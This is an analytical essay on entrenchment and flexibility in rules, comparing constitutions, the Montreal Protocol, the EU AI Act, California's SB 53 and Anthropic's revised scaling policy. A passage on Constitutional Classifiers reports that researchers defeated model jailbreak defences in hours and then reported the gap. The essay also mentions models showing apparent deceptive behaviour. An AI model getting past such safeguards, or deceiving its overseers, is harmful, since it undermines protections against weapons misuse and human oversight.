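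Under South Africa's 1996 constitution, for example, Parliament can amend most provisions with a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly. Changing the Bill of Rights also requires the support of six of the nine provinces in the second chamber. Changing the section on founding values, which include human dignity, the rule of law and regular multi-party elections, requires six provinces and 75 per cent of the Assembly. The same requirement protects the amendment rule itself. Without that protection, a two-thirds majority could first relax the rule and then rewrite the values.

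A simpler solution would be to make the whole text moderately hard to amend, and some evidence supports this. Donald Lutz compared 30 national constitutions and found that countries were more likely to replace a constitution that was either very easy or very hard to amend. Dixon and Landau reply that a constitution contains different kinds of provisions. A formula for sharing tax revenue between national and regional governments may stop working within a few years, while a guarantee of free elections should not need regular revision. A single moderate rule could make the formula too hard to amend and the guarantee too easy.

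In tiered constitutions, the most protected provisions also tend to be the most general. Dixon and Landau think this makes sense because drafters cannot foresee every way of attacking a democracy. A government can silence its critics without changing the free speech clause by taking control of the media regulator, weakening the courts and then bringing defamation suits. A list of protected provisions long enough to prevent all of this would make almost the whole constitution hard to amend. A general standard, such as a ban on altering the "fundamental structure" of the state, lets a court consider the combined effect of several changes.

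Precise rules work better where courts are weak, because the public can see for itself when a government breaks one. In 2017 allies of Paraguay's president tried to use an ordinary amendment to let him run again, although the constitution required a harder procedure for changing the length of terms. The Senate passed the proposal, mass protests followed, and the lower house rejected it. Dixon and Landau therefore recommend that many countries combine general standards with a few precise rules, such as term limits.

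They also warn against protecting too much, because a constitution with most of its contents in the upper tier is simply rigid. Supermajority requirements are unreliable too, because drafters cannot know how power will be divided among future parties. A two-thirds requirement forces rival parties to negotiate when several are strong, but a single dominant party may be able to meet it alone.

### How countries change the Montreal Protocol

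The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It lists the chemicals in annexes and sets a timetable for cutting the production and consumption of each. Its drafters knew that the science was unsettled, so they provided two ways of changing the treaty.

Both begin with an assessment. At least every four years, the parties review the controls using new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, with help from expert panels. Their options then depend on whether the chemical is already on the list.

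The parties can make an adjustment for a listed chemical under *Article 2*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). An adjustment can change the size and timing of the cuts, or the figure for how much damage a chemical does to the ozone layer. The treaty's secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal. That two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries that have extra time to comply and a majority of the other parties, so neither group can impose cuts on the other.

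An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records a set that the parties adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995. Most of these adjustments took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, without needing ratification by national parliaments.

Adding a chemical to the list, or removing one, requires an amendment. The parties adopt it at a meeting, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 they used this procedure to add hydrofluorocarbons, which barely affect the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The UK Government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) contains the text. The amendment came into force in 2019, but the United States had no obligations under it before ratifying it in 2022.

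The parties used both procedures at their London meeting in 1990. The original treaty had required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the decade. The parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. But the treaty had not listed methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent, so controlling it required an amendment. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments agreed at seven of the parties' meetings.

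Countries could accept being outvoted on a timetable because they had agreed in advance which chemicals the timetable would cover. The treaty makes existing obligations easy to tighten but doesn't let a majority impose obligations on a new subject. This is not simply a division between rigid principles and flexible technical detail, since the list of chemicals is also technical. A similar AI law might let a regulator demand stronger protection against biological misuse, but require new legislation before the regulator could act on a danger that the original law did not mention.

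### The compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). These duties are mostly general, but the Act relies partly on a numerical threshold to decide which models they apply to.

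Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Computation is easy to measure and developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a fixed computation threshold may miss dangerous models as training methods improve. As a hypothetical example, if better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years. A threshold between those figures would no longer cover the model,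 even though its abilities were the same. Meanwhile, cheaper computing would bring many unremarkable models over the threshold.

The Act therefore requires the Commission to change the number when necessary by delegated act, a regulation it makes under a power given to it by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can veto an individual delegated act. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 97*, the power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

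EU law allows delegated acts to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law. The threshold for "systemic" AI models arguably doesn't fit that description, because it helps decide which companies have the extra duties. Governments have also treated it as important. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

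The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. In July the EU amended other parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July kept the threshold at 10²⁵, even though many people considered that number outdated and a quick amendment procedure was available.

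### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves most of the detail about how to meet these duties to a Code of Practice, first published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code or show another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories must write their own safety frameworks. The Act requires developers to reduce risk, the Code explains what a framework must cover, and each developer supplies its own thresholds and tests.

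The Code's Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for risk within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the system works. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and adds a checklist, so companies got more detailed guidance without anyone having to amend the Act.

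This guidance has less legal force than a formal standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online guide updated in October 2026, explains that the Act presumes that a developer complies if it follows a harmonised standard. Following the Code brings no such presumption. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

### California's SB 53

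California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves even more to developers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework for their most advanced models. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests to use.

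Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They don't need anyone's approval for a framework or for changes to it, but if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy doesn't allow that delay. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

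SB 53 does set one technical threshold itself. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The California Department of Technology must review this definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send any recommended changes to the state legislature, which alone can adopt them.

The final version of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would instead have required a state agency to set the computation threshold from 2027, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. If the agency had failed to act, the original threshold would have stayed in force. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

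California has ended up with an odd tiered design. Only the legislature can change the rough measure of a model's size, but a developer can rewrite its definition of dangerous capability on its own. Both are technical rules that may need updating, and the developer's definition matters more for safety.

### Starting with principles and adding rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which predates the Code and SB 53, recommends that regulators begin mainly with principles, such as a requirement that the most advanced systems be "safe and secure". It recommends replacing some of these with specific rules as good practice becomes clearer, for example a required protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. A few requirements could be rules from the start.

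They assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Regulators have too little expertise to write detailed rules but can more easily judge whether a company's practices are adequate. This is a reason to let developers propose the details.

Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators and outside experts to watch closely how companies apply the principles. They think governments should urgently build up the staff and skills to do this. Without that oversight, their proposal would leave each developer to judge its own compliance. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

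Kaplow argues that rules are worth writing for situations that keep coming up, which gives some support to this order. Regulators who have seen twenty developers test for the same danger can write a better protocol than regulators who have seen two. However, their experience is only useful if the situation stays similar enough, and AI may change too much for that.

Governments have adopted the principles faster than they have set up oversight. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act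 enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). California's law relies mostly on publication and fines.

The move towards rules has been slow as well. In 2023 the Commission requested standards for "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act regulates separately. The European Parliament's guide reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard in October 2026. That standard concerns how a company manages quality, and the Commission's new checklist for general-purpose models concerns how a company assigns responsibility. These are only two documents, but they suggest that officials may find it easier to specify good procedures than good tests.

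### Splitting one commitment

A commitment on biological weapons shows how a text could fix duties and procedures while keeping technical detail amendable. The wording and numbers are invented, but the danger resembles the one in Anthropic's policy.

| Part | Wording | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer must not release a model that makes people with basic scientific training significantly more likely to succeed in making a biological weapon. | New legislation |
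| Procedure | Before each release, the developer tests the model and an outside reviewer publishes an opinion on the results. The developer must also publish any change to the test, with reasons. | New legislation |
| Test | The model answers 100 questions about laboratory work. If it scores 70 or more, it passes, and a listed set of safeguards must be in place before release. | The developer's decision |

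Passing this test means a model is capable enough to need the safeguards. Suppose the next five models score 82, 91, 96, 98 and 99. They all pass and get the same safeguards, which initially works as the drafters intended. But the test no longer distinguishes between models. The fifth may be able to plan an entire project and correct a beginner's mistakes, while the first could only answer questions. A 17-point gap on a quiz may not show that difference.

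If the test were entrenched along with the duty, the developer would have to keep running it until the legislature changed the requirement. It could also argue that applying the listed safeguards satisfied the law, even if the fifth model needed stronger ones. If the law contained only the duty, the developer would not have to show anyone how it had reached its decision.

If the duty is fixed but the test can be amended, the duty still applies to the fifth model, and the reviewer can say publicly that the quiz is no longer informative. The developer could then replace the quiz within weeks. For example, it might ask volunteers with science degrees to plan a harmless laboratory project, half with the model's help and half without, and compare how well the two groups do.

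The same freedom allows a much worse response. The developer could raise the pass mark from 70 to 100, and none of the five models would then need the safeguards. The developer would have to publish the change and give a reason, perhaps that the old mark was too cautious. The wording of the duty would not change. In this version of the procedure, the outside reviewer could object to the change but could not stop it.

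The drafters could prevent this by letting the developer tighten the test at will but requiring the reviewer's consent to loosen it. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol lets any country adopt stricter controls than the treaty requires, but no country can relax its obligations alone. To show which kind of change it was making, the developer would have to run the old and new tests on the same models. If a model that passed the old test failed the new one, the existing safeguards would stay until the reviewer agreed to remove them.

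### Whoever controls the detail can empty the duty

The altered pass mark illustrates the main objection to tiered design, which is that fixing a duty achieves little if somebody else can decide, case by case, that it doesn't apply. Ecuador's experience shows how this can happen even under a carefully written constitution.

Ecuador's 2008 constitution lets two-thirds of the National Assembly make ordinary amendments. Changes to the state's fundamental structure need a referendum, and restrictions on rights need a constituent assembly, a body convened to write a constitution. The Constitutional Court decides which procedure applies. In 2014 President Rafael Correa's supporters proposed abolishing presidential term limits, and the opposition argued that this required at least a referendum. The court allowed an ordinary amendment, partly reasoning that ending term limits expanded voters' right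 to choose their leaders. Dixon and Landau report that Correa by then had a high degree of control over the judiciary.

The court only had to classify the change as minor, so nobody needed to amend the protected provisions. Its reasoning then made the decision harder to reverse, because if abolishing term limits expanded rights, restoring the limits could count as restricting rights and require a constituent assembly. Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, scheduled a referendum before the court could rule, and voters restored the limits in 2018.

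Colombia's constitution has no clear tiers of amendment difficulty, yet its Constitutional Court prevented President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. The court was independent, and Uribe accepted its decision. This suggests that the independence of whoever enforces the limits on amendment matters more than how carefully the drafters wrote them. Dixon and Landau themselves hope only that tiers will act as a "speed bump" against some harmful changes.

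The objection is weaker against the Montreal Protocol than against the two AI laws, because many countries adjust the protocol's controls together and a country that wants to relax them has to persuade the rest. Under the AI Act, the Commission sets the compute threshold, and the companies it regulates have no vote. But those companies write the thresholds and tests in their own frameworks, so the strength of the Act's duties depends on how well a small unit can check them.

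SB 53 is the most exposed, because a developer could set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk so high that no model would reach them. It could then publish the framework and follow it exactly without having committed to anything that mattered. The duty to publish still lets critics challenge an absurd threshold, and a company may not want to defend one in public. Whether that pressure is enough depends on how companies behave and cannot be determined from the wording of the law.

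Neglecting technical detail can also weaken the duty that depends on it. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were not ready. SB 1047 would have prevented this kind of gap for its compute threshold by keeping the old number in force until an agency set a new one.

Defenders of tiered design can answer much of the objection by giving the final decision about tests to a regulator instead of the developer. Schuett and colleagues' assumptions suggest a workable division in which developers propose tests and the regulator accepts or rejects them, since judging a test takes less inside knowledge than inventing one. The regulator would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad test, and enough staff to examine a new one whenever models became too advanced for the old one.

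## The dispute over writing capability thresholds into AI safety frameworks

A regulator can judge a developer's tests only if somebody has decided what the tests should look for. AI companies and their critics disagree about whether a safety framework should name in advance the abilities that will trigger stronger safeguards. The dispute intensified in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the most significant update yet to the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of such promises.

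### What if-then commitments were meant to do

METR, then called ARC Evals, made the original case for capability thresholds in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted each developer to say in advance which dangerous capabilities its current protections could not handle, and whether it was prepared to pause if better protections were not ready in time.

METR thought such a policy could appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. People who thought danger was near could expect the company to stop in time, while those who thought the fears were exaggerated could expect the tests to find nothing and development to continue.

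Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, explained it at greater length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He called the triggering ability a "tripwire". In his main example, a model crosses it if it could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that causes catastrophic damage. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggested that a chance above 10 per cent might count as substantial. A company with such a model would have to ensure that determined users could not get such help from it and that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal its weights. Until it could do both, it should not release or even store the model.

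Nobody can run the experiment this definition implies, because the participants would be making real weapons. Karnofsky described easier substitutes, from laboratory trials with harmless organisms to simple questions about biology. Because these tests only approximate the real danger, he suggested leaving a buffer, so that safeguards come into force when tests show the tripwire is near.

Both proposals allowed exceptions. METR suggested that a developer could continue past a threshold if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else to prevent them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR and Karnofsky expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run. They hoped that companies would find out which commitments were practical and that governments would then enforce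 them.

### The case for fixing thresholds early

Outsiders can check a precise threshold more easily than a general duty. If a company promises to act once more than 10 per cent of novices succeed in a trial, an auditor can ask to see the trial and dispute the count. Real thresholds may be harder to check than this example, because some, like Anthropic's for biological weapons, contain no number.

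Writing the threshold early also leaves less room for motivated reasoning. In 2023 nobody knew which model would reach a given threshold or how much money a delay would cost, so drafters had less reason to choose a convenient one. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates how standards can drift when no threshold is written down. It lists commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since met, or nearly met, every condition on the list, and development has continued. The example can also be used to argue against early thresholds, because a rule that stopped all development at the first sign of deception in a laboratory test might have been a bad rule.

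Fixed thresholds also give staff a deadline. A company that expects a model to reach a threshold in two years can work out how many security engineers it needs to hire by then. The Carnegie Endowment report quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level.

After the 2026 rewrite, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that public anger is what enforces a voluntary commitment. A company that knows people will be furious if it breaks a promise has a reason to keep it. A list of goals also makes good behaviour more likely, but it does little to constrain a company that later changes its mind. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now offered "only statements of intent".

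He also quotes Chris Painter of METR, who worries about "frog-boiling". Without a tripwire, danger could increase gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

### Karnofsky's case against binding thresholds

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended Anthropic's rewritten policy on the day the company released it. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 but wrote in a personal capacity. He argued that a rigid commitment helps prevent wrong decisions later only if the people who wrote it anticipated the future well. Otherwise it makes the right decision harder, so in his view people who are unsure of their foresight should be slower to bind themselves.

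Karnofsky gave computer security as an example. To meet the standard for protecting model weights, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data could leave its systems. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet but worries that they drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by technically skilled employees with permission to use the weights.

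Karnofsky expects people who find a requirement unreasonable to follow its wording but neglect its purpose. The employees who care most about safety often do the compliance work, which can keep them from more important tasks. He fears a backlash against safety work in general if safety rules repeatedly cost a business a great deal and achieve little.

Karnofsky would rather set targets that are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running 5 kilometres, where he gets a better time when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for a world record. Anthropic's old policy based its targets on what would keep risk low, whether or not the company could meet them. At the policy's highest thresholds, people generally understood it to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds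 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

He noticed that staff felt less urgency about this daunting target than about the previous one. They could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the deadline came late.

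### The incentive not to declare a threshold reached

A threshold with burdensome consequences creates another problem if the company that would bear them also decides whether its model has crossed it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the highest thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky reports feeling enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough, but he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

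Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's evaluators see a 50 per cent chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means spending $10 million on better monitoring, managers may assume that the model has crossed it. If it means a year's pause and a loss of $5 billion, they have a strong reason to order more tests and favour the most reassuring result. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the heavier penalty makes an honest finding less likely. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, and Karnofsky expects it to stay ambiguous for a long time.

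The LessWrong commenter aysja drew a different conclusion from the same admission. If the prospect of a pause creates pressure to misrepresent the risk, aysja argued, there is reason to doubt that Anthropic can govern itself. Removing the pause would remove one reason to misreport, but it would also leave the company free to release an unsafe model while commercial pressure keeps growing. Karnofsky replied that people often feel pressure not to admit mistakes and that this does not show a failure of governance.

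The company could keep the burdensome consequence of crossing a threshold and let someone else decide when it applies. METR's original proposal and the Carnegie report both anticipated outside auditors. Karnofsky also favours outside review but thinks impartial reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and some may become major donors to the non-profit groups that could do the reviewing. He adds that governments are unlikely to want to comment publicly on individual companies. These are real difficulties in choosing a reviewer, but a better reviewer would make a precise threshold more useful.

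### What the fixed target achieved

Karnofsky and his critics agree that the old policy produced some results. Its third safety level called for strong defences against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving help it should refuse). Karnofsky believes Anthropic's defences against chemical and biological misuse would be weaker without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritised the Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

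Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to run them cheaply on every relevant conversation and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Partners who offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public target backed by leadership helped win their cooperation. Mowshowitz also counts the safeguards among the policy's successes, although he calls the improvement modest.

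It is less clear how much protection the safeguards provide. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated that almost any model's defences could be defeated in about ten hours. Others replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had explicitly excluded from those defences at the time. The researchers behind the example later got past the biological filters too, after around 40 hours of work, and reported the gap so that it could be closed. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the defences were worth all the effort.

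The critics also make concessions. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants the company to pause senselessly just because it once promised to, and he would rather it change the policy openly than break it quietly later. Karnofsky, in turn, accepts that vague, flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning and agrees that society cannot leave AI safety to the companies.

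### How well anyone can specify future risks

Karnofsky would keep specific lists of safeguards for fairly well-understood dangers, such as a novice using a model to make a biological weapon. For more advanced models, he prefers an approach closer to medicine regulation, where a developer must argue that the risk is low but can choose how to keep it low. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, also says that setting sharp thresholds years ahead proved extremely hard. Thomas sees some success in learning this from a voluntary policy, before a legislature could make the mistake permanent.

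Karnofsky had always been cautious about writing capability thresholds into safety frameworks, but his emphasis has changed. The Carnegie Endowment report warned that many current tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived in another year or two. Yet in December 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) still proposed six future capabilities that could deserve advance commitments. Two months later, Karnofsky began pushing for the changes that became Anthropic's new policy.

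In aysja's view, poor foresight calls for more caution, because people who can't measure a risk well enough to say where the danger begins also can't be confident that the next model is safe. Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by giving up red lines, but aysja thinks the uncertainty made them more necessary.

Karnofsky's examples do not all support the same conclusion. The weight-security standard caused trouble partly because it was poorly specified. Staff could not agree on what it meant and may have concentrated on the wrong measures. More precise wording could have settled the disagreement but might have tied staff even more closely to those measures.

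The highest thresholds failed for a different reason. Karnofsky argues that one company could not provide strong protection against state-backed theft in time without falling behind competitors that did not pause. He does not argue that this protection was unnecessary or that the drafters had described the danger badly. His argument is an objection to one company promising to pause on its own, and it would apply equally to a vague promise to keep risk low.

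A company could make a precise commitment conditional on specified actions by rivals. Anthropic's previous policy did this in part by allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold first without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks a company whose commitment depends on other companies should say so plainly from the start. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic often cannot tell how capable its competitors' models are or how well competitors protect them, especially when those models are used only internally. A badly judged condition could then require a pause that nobody thought wise.

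Governments have not yet adopted precise thresholds of their own. Karnofsky wrote in February that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in defined circumstances. One commenter objected that the EU's Code of Practice allows signatories to proceed only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's requirement is a serious duty, but signatories set their own thresholds under it.

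### How far to trust the company's later judgment

Founders of a constitution mostly bind other people, whereas a company that writes a safety framework binds its own future managers. Those managers may have better information than the drafters had, or face stronger temptations.

Karnofsky emphasises the better information. He does not believe any wording could make a company behave well if nobody inside it cared about safety. In his account, frameworks work because some employees take them seriously, and because the good practices they establish put pressure on other companies. He admits that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good Risk Report. He wants outsiders to compare the reports and the accompanying plans for reducing risk, rather than focus on each framework's wording.

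Critics worry more that companies will be tempted to abandon their commitments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it in unfavourable conditions. Competition was one of the conditions people foresaw in 2023. If a company can withdraw its promise because competition intensifies, the promise offers little protection in the case that worried people most.

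Another commenter on Karnofsky's post compared commitments to nuclear deterrence. A threat to retaliate may deter an attack only if the enemy believes the country would carry it out even when doing so no longer helped. Similarly, a credible promise to stop might have discouraged companies from racing in the first place. The comparison is weak in one respect, because retaliation harms the attacker while a pause may help a competitor. Karnofsky thinks some companies would treat Anthropic's pause as an opportunity.

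His objection to binding later decision-makers resembles Waldron's objection to entrenched rights. But Waldron was defending legislators, whom voters can remove, and the public cannot remove Anthropic's executives. Mowshowitz says people must now decide whether to trust the company's leaders. He expects Anthropic to do better than its least careful rival, but by its leaders' choice rather than because the policy requires it.

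Anthropic's record does not show how far to trust its commitments. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, once predicted a substantial chance that they would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was near zero. Anthropic had rewritten the policy before its models reached the highest thresholds, so nobody found out whether it would have kept the promise when doing so was hardest.

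### Learning or a broken promise

Anthropic and Karnofsky say the rewrite resulted from experience. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Karnofsky says he always regarded the original as a first version that the company would improve. His earlier writing gives this some support. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommended early release and repeated revision, and the Carnegie report called work on if-then commitments "experimenting and prototyping". Anthropic's policy also always allowed amendments.

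But Anthropic had encouraged people to expect more than an experiment. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for a British government summit in 2023, described protocols the company was adopting "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect. At the summit, Anthropic said that each safety level had an "if-then structure". When a sceptic complained that the policy left unclear when the company would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

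Supporters also used the policies to argue against other proposals. *RSPs are pauses done right*, another forum post, presented the policies as a concrete alternative to "nebulous" calls for a pause. People who accepted that argument may have given up on stronger measures in return for a promise that Anthropic later withdrew.

aysja thinks people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. Habryka compares the change to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them. The site may have reserved the right to amend, but its users would still feel cheated. Hubinger replied that he had been describing what Anthropic's policy said at the time, not predicting that it would stay the same.

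Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. He suspects there is some truth in the claim that people made important decisions because of that impression, but says he has seen few details of who promised what to whom. Thomas goes further and says many employees, himself included, showed poor judgment in how they presented the policy in 2023 and 2024.

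The rewrite could both reflect a lesson learned and break a promise, because finding out that a promise was unwise does not make up for letting down the people who relied on it. The practical disagreement is about how others should respond. Karnofsky wants them to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz thinks a company should face consequences for breaking its word even when it was right to do so.

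That consequence gives a voluntary framework much of the little entrenchment it has. Anthropic needed no referendum or supermajority to revise its policy, yet Karnofsky spent about a year getting the new version adopted and says it was far from true that the company could revise the policy at any time. He wants revision to remain somewhat difficult, though less so than it was for him, and he wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons without making every change hard. But the company decides whether its own reasons for a change are good enough, and its critics can respond only by trusting it less.

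## Whether detail makes constitutions change more often

Anthropic gave up its most demanding commitments after less than three years, but one company's experience cannot show whether detailed texts generally need more revision. Constitutions provide hundreds of cases. Political scientists who study them mostly use length as a rough measure of detail, because words are easy to count.

### Length and the revision rate

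In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), Donald Lutz compared the constitutions of American states and of other countries. He found more frequent amendments in longer constitutions and in those that were formally easier to amend. But his sample included few countries. Brown (2018), in *The Role of Constitutional Features in Judicial Review*, counts 22 and lists later cross-national studies that cover between 24 and 39.

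Versteeg and Zackin, who had more data, calculated a revision rate for each state and country, which is the share of years in which it amended or replaced its constitution. American states average 0.35, or about one year in three, and countries average 0.21, or about one year in five. Louisiana and India have the highest rates, both 0.68.

The US Constitution changes far less often. Versteeg and Zackin count 17 occasions on which Americans have amended it. Over the 225 years from 1789 to 2014, that is about 0.076 occasions per year, or one every 13 years. Their own figure is slightly lower, at 0.07, because a revision rate counts years with amendments rather than occasions, and the states ratified two amendments in 1913 and two more in 1933.

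Across states and countries combined, the correlation between length and revision rate was 0.51, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.51 gives about 0.26, so about a quarter of the variation in revision rate is associated with length.

There are large exceptions. Colorado's constitution is five times as long as Wisconsin's (74,522 words against 14,392), but their revision rates are close, at 0.47 and 0.39. Leaving aside very small countries and dictatorships, only Norway, Denmark and Japan have constitutions about as short as the American one. Norway has revised its constitution in 57 per cent of years, one of the highest rates in the world. Denmark's rate is lower than America's, and Japan has never amended its 1946 constitution.

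The measure also counts every year of change equally, however much changed. South Carolina's 200 amendments between 1971 and 1973 count as three years of change at most, the same as three minor corrections made in different years. If people tend to amend long constitutions in large batches, the revision rate understates how much more of their text changes than that of short ones.

### Tsebelis's regressions

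Tsebelis asked whether long constitutions change more often than one would expect from their amendment rules. He compared time inconsistency with the logarithm of length, so doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 words counts the same as doubling from 50,000 to 100,000. He did this for 100 democracies, and separately for 33 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Sample | Coefficient on log length | Standard error | Variation explained |
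|---|---|---|---|
| 100 democracies | 0.391 | 0.153 | 8% |
| 33 OECD countries | 0.541 | 0.306 | 11% |

A positive coefficient means that longer constitutions have more time inconsistency. The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the coefficient is at least about twice the standard error. The result for all democracies meets this threshold. The OECD coefficient is larger but not significant, because with only 33 cases, chance could fairly easily produce a coefficient of this size. The OECD result therefore doesn't rule out a link in rich countries.

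The slopes that Tsebelis quotes in his text, 0.34 for all democracies and 0.45 for the OECD, differ from those in his table. The slopes are positive in both places, so the direction of the result is not in doubt, but its exact size deserves little weight. The length of a country's constitution also predicts its time inconsistency only slightly better than guessing the average would.

He thinks this counts more against long constitutions than a simple link between length and amendments would. But he also reports no relationship between length and rigidity, so subtracting the amendment rate that rigidity predicts changes the link with length little. The regression therefore nearly repeats Lutz's finding with more countries.

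Tsebelis also found that countries with longer constitutions have lower incomes. Among 70 democracies, the coefficient on log length is −0.225 after controlling for education, natural resources, trade and investment. Also controlling for corruption shrinks it to −0.025, and among OECD countries from −0.264 to −0.044. Neither smaller figure is distinguishable from zero.

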